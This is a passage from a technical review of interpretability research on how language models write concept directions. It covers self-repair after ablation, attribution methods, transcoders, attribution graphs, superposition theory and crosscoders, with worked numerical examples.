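$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

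where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the score is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ablation makes the stream 2% shorter, so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the score falls by 0.21. A 2% change in length has hidden 58% of the head's effect.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they caution that this is only a rough guide. For one head in a small model, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, resample ablation shortened the residual stream on 91% of tokens, mean ablation on 99% and zero ablation on 100%. They suggest freezing the normalisation factor at its original value or avoiding zero ablation. This problem doesn't affect measurements of the stream's projection onto a concept direction before normalisation, but it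 does affect measurements of a behaviour such as refusal.

Most of the remaining repair came from components that changed their output. A few neurons in the last MLP block often accounted for much of it by erasing less than usual. In Llama-7B, the most important of the block's 11,008 neurons made up for at least 10% of one head's effect in more than 40% of the cases examined. Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 40% of the neurons in the block change slightly and mostly cancel each other. The summed repair from the top neurons can therefore exceed the total repair, the same problem that affects top-$k$ shares of a long list.

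These studies measured self-repair in next-token prediction. *The Hydra Effect* leaves open whether self-repair also happens for internal features, the case that matters for tracing a concept direction.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of what looks like self-repair was already happening before the ablation. In their view, an ablation is a dose, meaning a point on a scale of how much signal a component carries. Let a neuron's activations on a true statement and its false partner have midpoint $m$, and let $\Delta$ be the activation on the partner minus the activation on the current statement. Setting the neuron to a value $v$ gives the dose

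$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the model unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron the value it has on the opposite statement.

Standard ablations have very uneven effects on this scale. Suppose the neuron's activation is 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Replacing it with 3, the average over the dataset, gives a dose of 0 on both. Replacing it with zero gives a dose of −3 on the true statement, so the neuron signals "false" three times as strongly as a real false statement would. On the false statement the dose is +3, which triples the signal the ablation was supposed to remove. Mean ablation can also overshoot. For another pair with activations of 5 and 4.5, setting the neuron to 3 gives a dose of −7 on the true statement.

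The researchers then varied the dose to the one or two core neurons in each model and measured how much other components contributed to the right answer. Within the range from −1 to 1, the contribution of a component $r$ was close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is what $r$ contributes when the core neurons carry no signal, and $\gamma_r$ is how strongly that contribution depends on their signal. A component with negative $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight. It always opposes the core neurons' signal, so weakening that signal also weakens the opposition. Component N in the erasure example is a pure counterweight. It always adds −0.7 times P's signal, and the "repair" after an ablation is only the loss of that term.

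A backup that switches on when the signal fails would instead produce a curve that is flat at first and rises once the signal drops below some level. The team fitted lines to the contributions at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and used them to predict the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5, with a median error of 9% of each component's range of responses. Of the 81 directions in later layers that the core neurons could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. The team also revisited a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, where earlier work had described backup heads. Of the ten heads they could test, seven fit the line, and all seven were counterweights.

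Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses checked, far less than the 30% that Rushing and Nanda estimate. Both figures can be right, because reversing a neuron's signal doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream vector the way removing a head does.

This is good evidence that apparent repair can come from components that were already active, but it covers only one true-or-false task at one token position. The researchers also selected components whose write vectors correspond to words about truth, so the ratio of counterweights to other components may not hold elsewhere. A smooth response within the tested range doesn't rule out genuine backups among the components that didn't fit, or in tasks that several parts of a model can perform.

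### Why one ablation at a time can understate importance

With a counterweight, the direct score and the ablation measure different things. P adds 10 to the stream, but the result falls by only 3 when P is ablated. A researcher who sees only the ablation could conclude that P is a minor component.

Redundancy can hide a component completely. Suppose head A writes 6 along a direction, and head B would write 6 if A didn't. Ablating either one changes nothing, and ablating both removes all 6. Ahmad and colleagues saw a milder version in the models with two core neurons. At low doses, disturbing both neurons together changed the later components by more than the sum of the two separate effects, because when only one neuron is disturbed, the other still carries part of the signal.

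These effects can make a compact mechanism look diffuse. Suppose ten components each produce 10% of a behaviour, and the rest of the network restores 70% of whatever a single ablation removes. Each ablation then reduces the behaviour by 3%, so the ten components together appear to account for only 30% of it. A researcher might attribute the missing 70% to thousands of components too weak to detect.

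Rushing and Nanda are less worried about self-repair in circuit discovery, which only has to decide whether a component matters. They note that importance is heavy-tailed, so even a large reduction leaves the main components well above the rest. This argument doesn't apply to a long table of similar values. If neighbouring entries differ by a few percent and the amount of repair varies between components, the repair can determine the ranking.

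The most direct check is to ablate the top candidates together, as well as one at a time. Varying the ablation strength also helps. If the effect changes linearly with strength, that suggests another component was already counteracting the candidates, while a sudden change suggests a backup component that starts compensating once they are weakened enough.

### Different neurons on different prompts

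A long tail can also come from averaging over prompts. Suppose that on each prompt, 20 neurons drawn at random from a pool of 10,000 each write 1 along the concept direction. Over 1,000 prompts, each neuron is active about twice, so its average contribution is about 0.002. The averages still sum to 20, but they are spread over thousands of neurons, with a participation ratio of about 6,700, compared with 20 on any single prompt.

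Real neurons do vary this much between prompts. Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in a small model and listed, for each token, the ten neurons that did most to repair the loss. No neuron was on the list for more than 16% of the tokens. The neuron circuits that Li and Subramani found also overlapped little across prompts. Each of the specialised sentiment neurons that Tigges and colleagues described would look negligible in an average over many reviews.

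Averaging directions can erase an effect as well as spread it out. Mehrafarin and Konstas built a separate direction for each question from states in the model's own reasoning, and rotated the last hidden state of the prompt towards it. This raised Llama's average accuracy from 46% to 85%. When they averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, accuracy stayed at 46%, even on the questions used to compute the average. This is an extreme case, because each direction comes from states already known to produce the right answer, and may largely encode that answer.

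The same objection applies to the toxicity results. Yang and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over about 24,000 generated tokens. The effect would look spread across many neurons in their table whether the same neurons made tiny changes on every token or a few neurons, different each time, made large changes on each token.

Telling these cases apart requires computing the participation ratio, or the number of neurons needed to reach 80% of the net, for each prompt before averaging. With matched prompts, this can be done for the class contrast, because each pair gives its own table of differences. If the typical pair needs 20 neurons and the averaged table needs thousands, the concept has many specialised writers, and sorting the prompts by which neurons are active should show what each group responds to. If single pairs also need thousands, averaging doesn't explain the large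 count.

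## How the unit and the attribution method change the count

Averaging over prompts can turn a short list of contributors into a long one. Even on a single prompt, what a researcher counts as a part of the network and how they score the parts can have the same effect. Depending on these two choices, the same computation can seem to need 200 parts or 100,000.

### One MLP block, divided two ways

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora and colleagues show this with subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. Each prompt, such as "The parents", has a partner, such as "The parent", that takes the other verb form. Harder versions put another noun before the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". The researchers ranked the model's parts on 300 such pairs, then measured the faithfulness of the highest-ranked parts on 40 other pairs, ablating only the remaining parts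 of the same kind.

One study divided the MLP blocks into units in two ways, either as neurons, measured by their activations, or as coordinates of the block's output, the 4,096 numbers that each block adds to the residual stream. Either set of values is enough to compute exactly what the block adds, but circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates.

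The counts differ because a neuron's write vector usually has some weight in nearly every coordinate. In a four-dimensional stream, a neuron with write vector (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and an activation of 2 adds (1, −1, 1, 1). A researcher would count this as one part by neuron or four by coordinate, and each coordinate also includes the output of every other neuron in the block. Arora and colleagues suggest that neurons are the more natural unit because the nonlinear function acts separately on each neuron but not on each output coordinate. Earlier circuit studies had used output coordinates as their baseline when testing learned features, which made neurons look like a worse unit than they are.

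The choice of unit also affects where the computation seems to happen. The top-ranked output coordinates were mostly in the last two layers, while the top-ranked neurons were spread more evenly through the network.

### Two ways to score a neuron

A circuit is made up of the top-ranked neurons, so its size depends on how good the ranking is. If a method ranks an essential neuron 5,000th, the circuit must include at least 5,000 neurons to work. The measured size is therefore only an upper limit on the number of neurons needed.

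Arora and colleagues started with integrated gradients. Let $m$ be the logit (the model's raw score for a word) of the right verb minus that of the wrong one. Let $v(x)$ be a neuron's activation on the original sentence and $v(x')$ its activation on the partner sentence. The method moves the activation from $v(x')$ to $v(x)$ in $n$ steps. At each step it computes the gradient, which is how fast $m$ changes as the activation changes. The score is the average gradient times the total change in activation:

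$$\text{IG}(v) = \Delta v \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\bigg|_{v(x') + \frac{i}{n}\Delta v} \qquad \Delta v = v(x) - v(x')$$

Averaging the gradient over several steps helps when a neuron's effect levels off. Suppose $m$ rises by 3 as the neuron's activation goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. If the activation goes from 0 to 4, the true effect is 3. The gradient at the final activation is zero, so a method that used only that point would score the neuron 0. With ten steps, the gradient is 3 at the activations 0.4 and 0.8 and zero at the other eight, so the average is 0.6 and the score is 2.4.

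A neuron's score equals the effect of patching it if that neuron is moved alone and in enough steps. But Arora and colleagues used ten backward passes, far too few to move hundreds of thousands of neurons one at a time. So many neurons have to move together, and each neuron's score then depends partly on the others.

Relevance patching (RelP) needs only one backward pass. It runs the model normally, but treats the attention weights, the normalisation denominator, and one factor of the activation function as constants when computing gradients. This makes the gradient less sensitive to whether a neuron is on a flat or steep part of its activation curve.

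One nonlinearity remains, because a gated MLP multiplies two signals that both depend on the stream. Suppose the two signals are $3t$ and $2t$, where $t$ is the strength of some pattern in the stream, so the neuron's activation is $6t^2$. At $t = 1$ the activation is 6 but the gradient is 12, so multiplying the gradient by $t$ gives the pattern twice the credit it deserves. RelP halves the gradient at every such product, so the credit it passes back matches the output. The neuron's score is

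$$\text{RelP}(v) = \Delta v \cdot \frac{\partial m_{\text{RelP}}}{\partial v}$$

where the gradient comes from the modified backward pass.

When integrated gradients was used to choose the neurons, their circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder features, which a separate network learns so that only a few are active at a time. RelP removed this difference in size, and about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the four sentence types. RelP is used only to choose the neurons, and the circuits are tested on the original model.

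The count of 200 treats a neuron at each token position as a separate unit, so a neuron that matters at two words counts twice. For a sentence like "The secretaries near the cars", the model has about 2.75 million such neuron-position pairs, and the circuit contains less than 0.01% of them. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, too, circuits made of neurons were much smaller than circuits made of output coordinates.

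Even this short list includes smaller contributors. At the last noun before the verb, the top three neurons score 0.52, 0.36 and 0.27, and those ranked around twentieth still score above 0.1. Connections between neurons are far more numerous. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, the best method needed about 100,000 of them to pass 80% faithfulness.

### When the ranking is learned

An attribution method can learn its scores instead of computing them from a formula. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora and colleagues start every part of the network with the same score. At each training step, they pick a random circuit size, move the lower-scoring parts towards their values on the partner prompt, and adjust the scores to keep the model's original answer. This produces one ranking meant to work at every circuit size.

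The rankings from this method and from weaker gradient methods differed clearly for MLP blocks but not for attention heads. A long list of MLP contributors from a weak method may therefore be partly due to ranking errors, and the contrast between a few heads and many neurons may be smaller than it looks.

But a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee a good account of the computation. The learned method scored 5.6 on a public benchmark that uses the area under the faithfulness curve, and the runner-up scored 1.95. Circuits that matched the full model at every size would score 1, so the learned method's circuits preferred the right answer several times more strongly than the model does. A method can achieve this by ranking the components that oppose the answer last, which means it can score higher by leaving out parts of the model's real computation.

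### From a verb to a concept direction

The 200 neurons account for a difference between two output logits, not a concept direction. Both scoring methods work for any single number the network computes, so a researcher could set $m$ to the projection onto a concept direction and leave everything else unchanged. It is uncertain whether the count would stay near 200.

Closely matched prompts, like the verb prompts, would help. Toxic and harmless comments usually differ in more than toxicity, so the ranking could include neurons that respond to those other differences.

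The same neurons would also have to matter across inputs. Each of the four sentence types is a template, so hundreds of prompts have nearly the same structure. A broad concept such as toxicity appears in many forms, so the neurons that matter for it are more likely to differ from prompt to prompt.

A small circuit can be faithful even when the neurons outside it write a lot, because their contributions may cancel, as in the invented list of 10,000 contributions. To test this for a concept direction, a researcher would need to measure the gross contribution of those neurons as well as the circuit's faithfulness.

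The ranking method may also help explain the low shares for toxic neurons in the preference fine-tuning study. The researchers chose the 256 neurons only by their alignment with the probe, and ranking by effect might have found a set of the same size with a larger effect.

There is some evidence that neuron circuits can be small for tasks other than grammar. Arora and colleagues used RelP to select 257 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", then hand-picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. One of these responds to "is" in statements about state capitals. Changing its activation alone could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions.

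### Looking past a dense set of neurons

If thousands of neurons do write a direction, a researcher can still ask what drove them all. One approach is to treat the MLP block as linear near the current input. Let $u$ be the direction in the block's output, $k_i$ and $v_i$ the input weights and write vector of neuron $i$, and $\phi$ the activation function. The gradient of the block's output along $u$, with respect to the stream $x$ entering the block, is

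$$g(x) = \sum_i \phi'(k_i \cdot x)\,(u \cdot v_i)\,k_i$$

This reduces thousands of neurons to one vector in the stream. The dot product of $g$ with an earlier component's output estimates how much that component contributed to $u$ through the whole block. The same formula works for a sparse autoencoder feature that depends on many neurons. (For a gated MLP, the gradient has a term for each of the two signals.)

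The estimate can be wrong near a threshold. Suppose a neuron outputs $\max(0, s - 1)$, and two attention heads contribute 0.7 and 0.5 to its input $s$. Its output is 0.2 and its gradient is 1, so the estimated effects of the heads are 0.7 and 0.5. But removing either head lowers the output by only 0.2, because the neuron switches off. The vector $g$ also changes from one input to the next, so researchers have to check that a result from one prompt holds for others.

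### Replacing neurons with learned features

A transcoder avoids the linear approximation by learning a substitute for the MLP block, made of features that are rarely active. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer version. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and is active only when its input passes a threshold. An active feature can write to the MLP output of its own layer and every later layer, with a separate write vector for each. Training minimises the error in reconstructing the MLP outputs, plus a penalty on active features. Around a hundred features are active at each token position.

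Counting features instead of neurons makes the list of contributors much shorter, partly because of the penalty used to train the features. A short list of features is therefore weaker evidence of a compact computation than a short list of neurons would be.

The substitute is also imperfect. The largest dictionary for an 18-layer test model had 10 million features. When it replaced all the MLP blocks, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. (The researchers left out easy prompts, where the model was at least 80% confident.)

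To trace one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add error terms for whatever the features fail to reconstruct, so the totals match the original model exactly. They also fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values for that prompt. Each feature's input is then an exact sum of contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and error terms. An attribution graph shows these items as nodes and their contributions as connections, ending at the logit of the predicted token. The full graph is too large to read, so they remove the nodes and connections with the least influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and loses 20% of the explained behaviour.

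### Tracing a probe score

In Concept-Targeted Attribution, Palit and colleagues replace the logit at the end of the graph with a probe score. At each layer, they compute a difference-in-means direction at the last token from 5,000 texts with the concept and 5,000 without, holding some out for testing. They choose the layer where the average score of concept texts rises most steeply. The last step of the graph is ordinary direct feature attribution, with transcoder features in place of neurons. The earlier steps show which features and tokens activated those transcoder features. Palit and colleagues keep the features that together explain 80% of the effect.

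For each prompt they also build the usual graph for the next token and compare the two. Some features appear only in the probe graph, some only in the token graph, and some in both. The table gives the results of ablating the probe-only features and, separately, the shared ones in Gemma-2-2B.

| Concept (layer) | Original score | Probe-only features | Score without them | Next token changed | Shared features | Score without them | Next token changed |
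|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (22) | 102.5 | 190 | 41.3 | 0% | 166 | 36.5 | 38% |
| Sentiment (21) | 28.3 | 203 | −12.1 | 0% | 174 | 0.6 | 30% |
| Reasoning (15) | −21.4 | 130 | −16.4 | 0% | 195 | −11.2 | 17% |
| Truthfulness (14) | 41.9 | 168 | 29.8 | 25% | 190 | 2.9 | 67% |

Ablating the features found only in the token graph had the opposite effect. It changed the next token on at least 92% of prompts but moved every probe score by less than 1. Gemma-2-2B can therefore represent toxicity through features that have little effect on its next token.

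The separation is partly built in, because Palit and colleagues sorted the features by which target they influence. The experiment is still a test, because the graphs come from a substitute network and their predictions could have failed in the original network. The raw toxicity score isn't a contrast between toxic and harmless inputs, so its fall from 102.5 to 41.3 is not necessarily a 60% loss of the toxicity signal.

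The probe graphs for all four concepts contain between 325 and 377 features. By this count, toxicity is no more compact than truthfulness. The concepts differ mainly in how influence is distributed within the graphs and how often the same features recur.

### Concentration and probe accuracy

Palit and colleagues computed 35 statistics of the graph at each layer, including the Gini coefficient of the nodes' influence, and used them to train a model that predicts the probe's accuracy at that layer. The rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.91, compared with 0.08 for a baseline that used only the layer's depth. They report that the layers where the probe is accurate have concentrated graphs, with a few dominant nodes and stronger connections.

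That description fits some concepts better than others. Concentration was significantly higher at accurate layers for toxicity and sentiment but not for reasoning, and for truthfulness only the density of connections differed significantly. Depth alone is also a stronger baseline than it looks. When the researchers removed the differences in average accuracy between concepts, it gave a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.93 for the full model. They also traced the difference-in-means direction but measured accuracy with a different direction, corrected for the scatter of the examples. The statistics therefore describe how the model writes one direction but predict how well another separates the classes.

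Another test examined whether the presence of particular features predicts the probe's score on a prompt. For toxicity, most of the predictive power came from two first-layer features, one that responds to insults about mental capacity and one that responds to strong expletives. Each appeared in about half of the prompts.

Sentiment was much less predictable. Its most common feature appeared in 87 of 100 prompts and was about equally active on positive and negative reviews, so it probably marks the text as a review. For reasoning, the clearest feature responds to comparisons such as "formal or casual". It appeared in 71 reasoning graphs and in none for simple factual recall, but it may reflect the wording of the dataset's questions more than reasoning itself.

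The paper describes the truthfulness circuit as "sparse and mid-layer" in one passage and the representation as more broadly distributed in others. Both can be true if each prompt uses a few strong features and these features differ between prompts. Consistent with this, three of the most informative features each appeared in only 14 to 21 of 100 prompts.

The results are weaker in the second model, Llama-3.2-1B. Its truthfulness graph had about 11 probe-only features, and removing them left the score at 0.11. The probe at that layer, the second of 16, was right 55.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Eleven is the smallest count in the study, but it is weak evidence of a compact circuit because there was almost no signal to trace. For toxicity, removing the probe-only features lowered the score from 0.43 to −0.10, while removing the shared ones raised it to 0.67.

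### What the graphs can leave out

Palit and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs depend on the transcoder. If it merges two concepts into one feature, or has no feature for a concept, the graph can't show what the model did. Reconstruction errors also leave gaps, because error terms have no incoming connections and the trace stops at each one. The graphs also don't explain why attention moves information from one token to another, because the attention patterns are held fixed.

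Training may also push a cross-layer transcoder to skip steps. Suppose one MLP block separately detects a dangerous object in a request and a demand for instructions, and a later block writes the refusal direction only when both are present. Three active features would describe this accurately. But a single feature in the first block could detect one particular combination, such as "build" with "bomb", and write all three outputs.

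The training penalty favours this shortcut. The penalty on a feature depends on its activation and the length of all its write vectors concatenated. Three write vectors of length 1 have a concatenated length of $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.7$, so one feature that writes all three incurs a smaller penalty than three features that write one each. The graph would then run directly from the words to refusal, although the model depends on the step in between. The shortcut is less likely for concepts that appear in many forms, because it needs a separate feature for each combination. For example, 50 objects and 20 phrasings would take 1,000 features.

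The same flexibility is legitimate when several layers strengthen the same signal. One cross-layer feature can then describe them all, so the graph has one entry where a layer-by-layer account would have many. It is hard to distinguish this case from the shortcut. Some cross-layer transcoders trained on GPT-2 small have several times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while transcoders limited to one layer each have similar numbers throughout. The shortcut would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that any particular graph is wrong.

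The toxicity result raises the same doubt. Two first-layer features may dominate because insults and expletives are easy to recognise from single words, or because the transcoder folded later processing into them. Tracing the same probe score with single-layer transcoders, whose features can't write past their own layer, would help distinguish these explanations. Ablating the original neurons in the middle layers would also help. If the probe score falls sharply where the graph shows almost no features, the graph is missing a step.

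## Superposition within and across layers

A concept direction usually has fewer contributors when they are counted as learned features than as neurons. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents or computes more features than it has neurons by using a combination of shared neurons for each feature. If a network writes a concept direction this way, the long list of contributing neurons is correct, but those neurons are parts of one code rather than separate causes.

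### More features than dimensions

A space with $n$ dimensions has at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposes that networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than they have dimensions. The features then interfere with each other, because an active feature makes others that overlap slightly with it look slightly active too.

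Features that share dimensions interfere little with each other if few are active at once. "Toy Models of Superposition" describes a small network trained to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

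In a residual stream with 2,304 dimensions, an unrelated feature of strength 1 typically has a projection of about 0.02 on a given concept direction. Fifty such features typically have a combined projection of about 0.15, so a concept with a projection of 1 is still easy to read.

A single neuron can write along any direction in the stream, however crowded the stream is, so sharing the stream's dimensions doesn't by itself explain the long neuron tables. Using many neurons per feature becomes useful when an MLP block has to compute more features than it has neurons. Some neurons must then serve several features, and if each feature relied on only one neuron, later layers couldn't distinguish features that shared a neuron. Giving each feature a different combination of neurons solves this problem. Fifty neurons can form more than two million different groups of five, and if two groups share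 one neuron, activating one feature gives the other only a fifth of its full reading.

A feature can also be spread over several neurons without superposition. If one feature activates two neurons in the pattern (1, 1) and another in the pattern (1, −1), both neurons serve both features, but the patterns are perpendicular and two neurons are enough for two features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines superposition by overlapping feature directions that a decoder can still read, rather than by neurons that respond to several features. By that definition, a long list of components that write to a concept direction is not by itself evidence of superposition.

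### Computing every pair with few neurons

A layer can store a feature, which means keeping its value readable, or compute one, which means producing a value that the earlier layers didn't contain. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a simple case of computing features. A layer receives $m$ yes-or-no inputs, of which only a few are active at once, and has to compute the AND of every pair, which is 1 if both inputs are active and 0 otherwise. The obvious solution uses one neuron per pair, with output $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, so 1,000 inputs require 499,500 neurons.

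Their construction instead connects each neuron to a random subset of the inputs, with weight 1 and a bias of −1. The neuron's output is the number of active inputs in its subset minus one, or zero if that is negative. Averaging the outputs of the neurons whose subsets contain both members of a pair gives the readout for that pair.

Suppose each of a layer's 2,000 neurons connects to each of 1,000 inputs with probability 0.1. A neuron then has about 100 inputs, which form about 4,950 pairs, and each pair appears in about 20 neurons. The table gives the expected readings when only inputs A, B and C are active.

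| Pair | Output of a neuron connected to both members | Average reading |
|---|---|---|
| A and B (both active) | 1, plus 1 if it also connects to C | 1.1 |
| A and D (one active) | 1 for each of B and C that it connects to | 0.2 |
| D and E (neither active) | 0, unless it connects to at least two of A, B and C | 0.03 |

The readout for a pair is always at least 1 when both members are active. For the readout of A and D to reach 1, the pair's 20 neurons would need 20 accidental connections to B and C, and they typically have four. A threshold just below 1 therefore separates pairs with both members active from the rest almost perfectly, except for a handful of pairs that happen to share fewer than five neurons. The layer computes about 250 ANDs per neuron.

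The published savings describe how the neuron count grows, not the size of any actual layer. The paper's abstract gives a count that grows as the two-thirds power of the number of inputs $m$, which is 100 neurons for 1,000 inputs before logarithmic factors. In the theorems, that rate applies to deep networks. For a single layer, the count grows only as the square root of $m$, even when the inputs are in superposition, and more slowly still when each input has its own dimension. But the logarithmic factors are large. When each input has its own dimension, the count grows as the eighth power of the logarithm, which Shi and colleagues put at 25 billion for a million inputs. The same formula gives about 97 million for 1,000 inputs, nearly 200 times the number of pairs. The example above needs far fewer neurons because it allows occasional errors, while the proof has to cover every admissible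 input.

Errors also build up if one such layer feeds another. Hänni and colleagues deal with this by alternating the AND layers with layers that round each feature back towards 0 or 1. Real networks may do something similar. In GPT-2 small, slightly changing an activation vector often leaves the output almost unchanged, which Hänni and colleagues count as weak evidence for error correction.

### Directions that no one uses

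Hänni and colleagues prove that even a layer with random weights, if it is wide enough, contains a readout for the AND of every pair of inputs. The readout gives every neuron a weight of the same size, positive if the two inputs push the neuron in the same direction and negative if they push it in opposite directions. This works because two pushes in the same direction produce a larger output on average than two in opposite directions.

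A probe trained on a combination of simpler features could pick up a value that is readable only by accident. Every neuron in the layer would contribute to that value, so its table of contributors would be long even though the rest of the network might not use it at all. High probe accuracy doesn't rule this out, but changing the model's behaviour by steering along the direction mostly does. Steering has worked for toxicity, refusal and emotion, so those directions can't be only accidental readouts. Directions for concepts that researchers have only probed still could be.

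### How much a layer can compute

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove a limit on how far the sharing can go. Consider all the ordered lists of $m'$ pairwise ANDs that a layer might have to compute. There are at least $m'!$ of them, so specifying one takes about $m' \log m'$ bits, and the network's parameters must supply those bits. A layer with $n$ neurons and an $n \times n$ weight matrix has $n^2$ parameters, each with a fixed number of bits. It follows that

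$$n \ge c\,\sqrt{m' \log m'}$$

for some constant $c$, and that $n$ neurons can compute at most on the order of $n^2 / \log n$ features. The bound still holds if the network may err on some inputs, and it doesn't depend on the activation function. They also give a construction that comes within a factor of $\sqrt{\log m'}$ of the limit.

If we ignore constants, 10,000 neurons can compute about 7.5 million features, or 750 per neuron. Storing features takes far fewer neurons, because the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width. A layer may therefore pass along many more features than it computes, and most of the features a probe could find in the stream at a given layer may come from elsewhere.

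The formula gives about 3,000 neurons for 499,500 features, more than the 2,000 in the example. Shi and colleagues explain that such results don't conflict because the bound applies to an architecture that must be able to compute any list in the family, depending on its weights. Computing all pairs is a single fixed task, so the weights don't have to specify which ANDs to compute. For the same reason, the bound doesn't limit how compactly a network could compute one particular concept, such as toxicity. It also doesn't determine how many neurons write each feature.

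### What small networks learn

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. In an early example from Elhage and colleagues, a small network learned to compute the absolute values of more inputs than it had dimensions. According to Shi and colleagues, the network controlled interference by pairing neurons. One neuron pushed up an output it shouldn't have affected, a second pushed that output down, and the final nonlinearity removed any negative remainder. In an attribution table, the two would appear as opposing contributions that mostly cancel. Superposition could therefore explain some of the gap between gross and net contributions, as well as the number of contributors.

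Later evidence was less clear. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to compute 100 functions, and it did better than a network that computes 50 functions perfectly and ignores the rest. Bhagat and colleagues traced the advantage to the network's architecture, which had the side effect of mixing the inputs together in the target. When they removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared.

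*Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, July 2026) reports a clearer result, obtained by removing the mixing and changing the loss. The network has 50 neurons and must compute $\max(0, x)$ for each of 100 inputs, about two of which are active at a time. It learned only half the functions when trained on squared error, but learned all 100 about equally well when trained on the fourth power of the error. The fourth power weights large errors more heavily, so one error of 1 adds as much loss as 16 errors of 0.5, compared with four under squared error. Every exponent tested above 2 had the same effect.

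Each input activates 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron serves 10 to 12 inputs. The choice of neurons identifies the input, at least in the pairs tested. When one input's activations were placed on another input's neurons, the strongest output was always the second input's. The outputs average about 81% of the correct value, because shrinking them limits how much an active input leaks into the others.

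Which neurons serve which input hardly matters. The researchers described the network with only three numbers (the weight inside a group, the weight outside it, and the output scale) plus the list of groups. This simplified network had 1.13 times the trained network's loss, while ignoring half the inputs gave 28 times the loss. When the researchers replaced the learned groups with designed groups of five neurons that shared the work evenly and overlapped as little as possible, the loss was 1.12 times the trained network's. Random groups with reduced overlap gave 1.36 times. If concept directions in language models work like this, which neurons contribute to a direction is largely an accident of training.

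The network has a single layer, its task is unlike language, and language models don't train on a fourth-power loss. The result therefore shows only that training can produce such a code and that the loss function affects whether it does.

### One computation split over several layers

The neurons in the AND construction don't have to be in the same layer. Suppose the residual stream has one subspace for the inputs and a separate one for the outputs, and each of the 2,000 neurons is placed in a random layer of a 20-layer network. Every neuron can read the inputs, since the stream preserves them. No neuron reads the output subspace, so the partial outputs there can't affect the computation. After the last layer, the sum is exactly what a single layer would have produced.

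Each pair now has about one neuron per layer, and each layer adds about 5% of the final signal. Halfway through the network, about half the neurons have written about half the signal, so readings of the direction are noisier than at the end. A researcher who traced the signal would see it rise steadily with depth and would find no single layer where the model computes the feature. The drawback is delay, because later layers can't rely on the feature until enough neurons have written it.

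Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, argue that real transformers have reasons to spread a feature across layers. Two neighbouring layers work almost in parallel, since both read nearly the same residual stream and add to it. If a model has more layers than a computation has steps, it can divide one step among several layers.

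In the toy network, no contributor depends on another, so ablating the early contributors leaves the activations of the later ones unchanged, whereas it would change them in a chain where each layer builds on the previous one. Refusal doesn't seem to work purely like the toy network, because Weng and colleagues found that later MLP blocks respond to what earlier attention writes.

### Crosscoders

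A sparse autoencoder reads one layer, so a feature that persists through ten layers appears in ten separate dictionaries. In an example from Lindsey and colleagues, two features combine into a third over several layers, and the separate dictionaries contain 13 features where there should be three.

They designed the crosscoder to avoid this duplication and to recover features that several layers write jointly. It takes the activations $a^l$ of every layer $l$, combines them into one set of feature activations, and reconstructs all the layers from that set:

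$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l W^l_{\text{enc}}\, a^l + b\Big) \qquad\qquad \hat{a}^l = W^l_{\text{dec}}\, f + b^l$$

Each feature has one activation but a separate direction in every layer. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, which is the feature's activation times the summed lengths of its directions in all layers. At equal activations, three directions of length 1 add the same penalty whether they belong to one feature or to three. Merging features across layers therefore doesn't reduce this penalty, whereas it does reduce the one described earlier for cross-layer transcoders. Merging still helps because it frees dictionary entries for other features.

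On an 18-layer model, crosscoders reached a lower loss than separate autoencoders with the same total number of features, but needed about twice the computation to match the autoencoders' loss. Most features were strongest in one layer and faded gradually on either side. Many changed direction from layer to layer while remaining strong. This drift matters for tracing because a neuron in layer 5 may write a concept along its direction in that layer but score close to zero against the direction measured in a much later layer.

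Cross-layer superposition predicts the feature's gradual growth across layers, but the growth would also occur if one layer computed the feature and later layers amplified it. Lindsey and colleagues say that telling these cases apart requires circuit analysis.

### Features that depend on one or two layers

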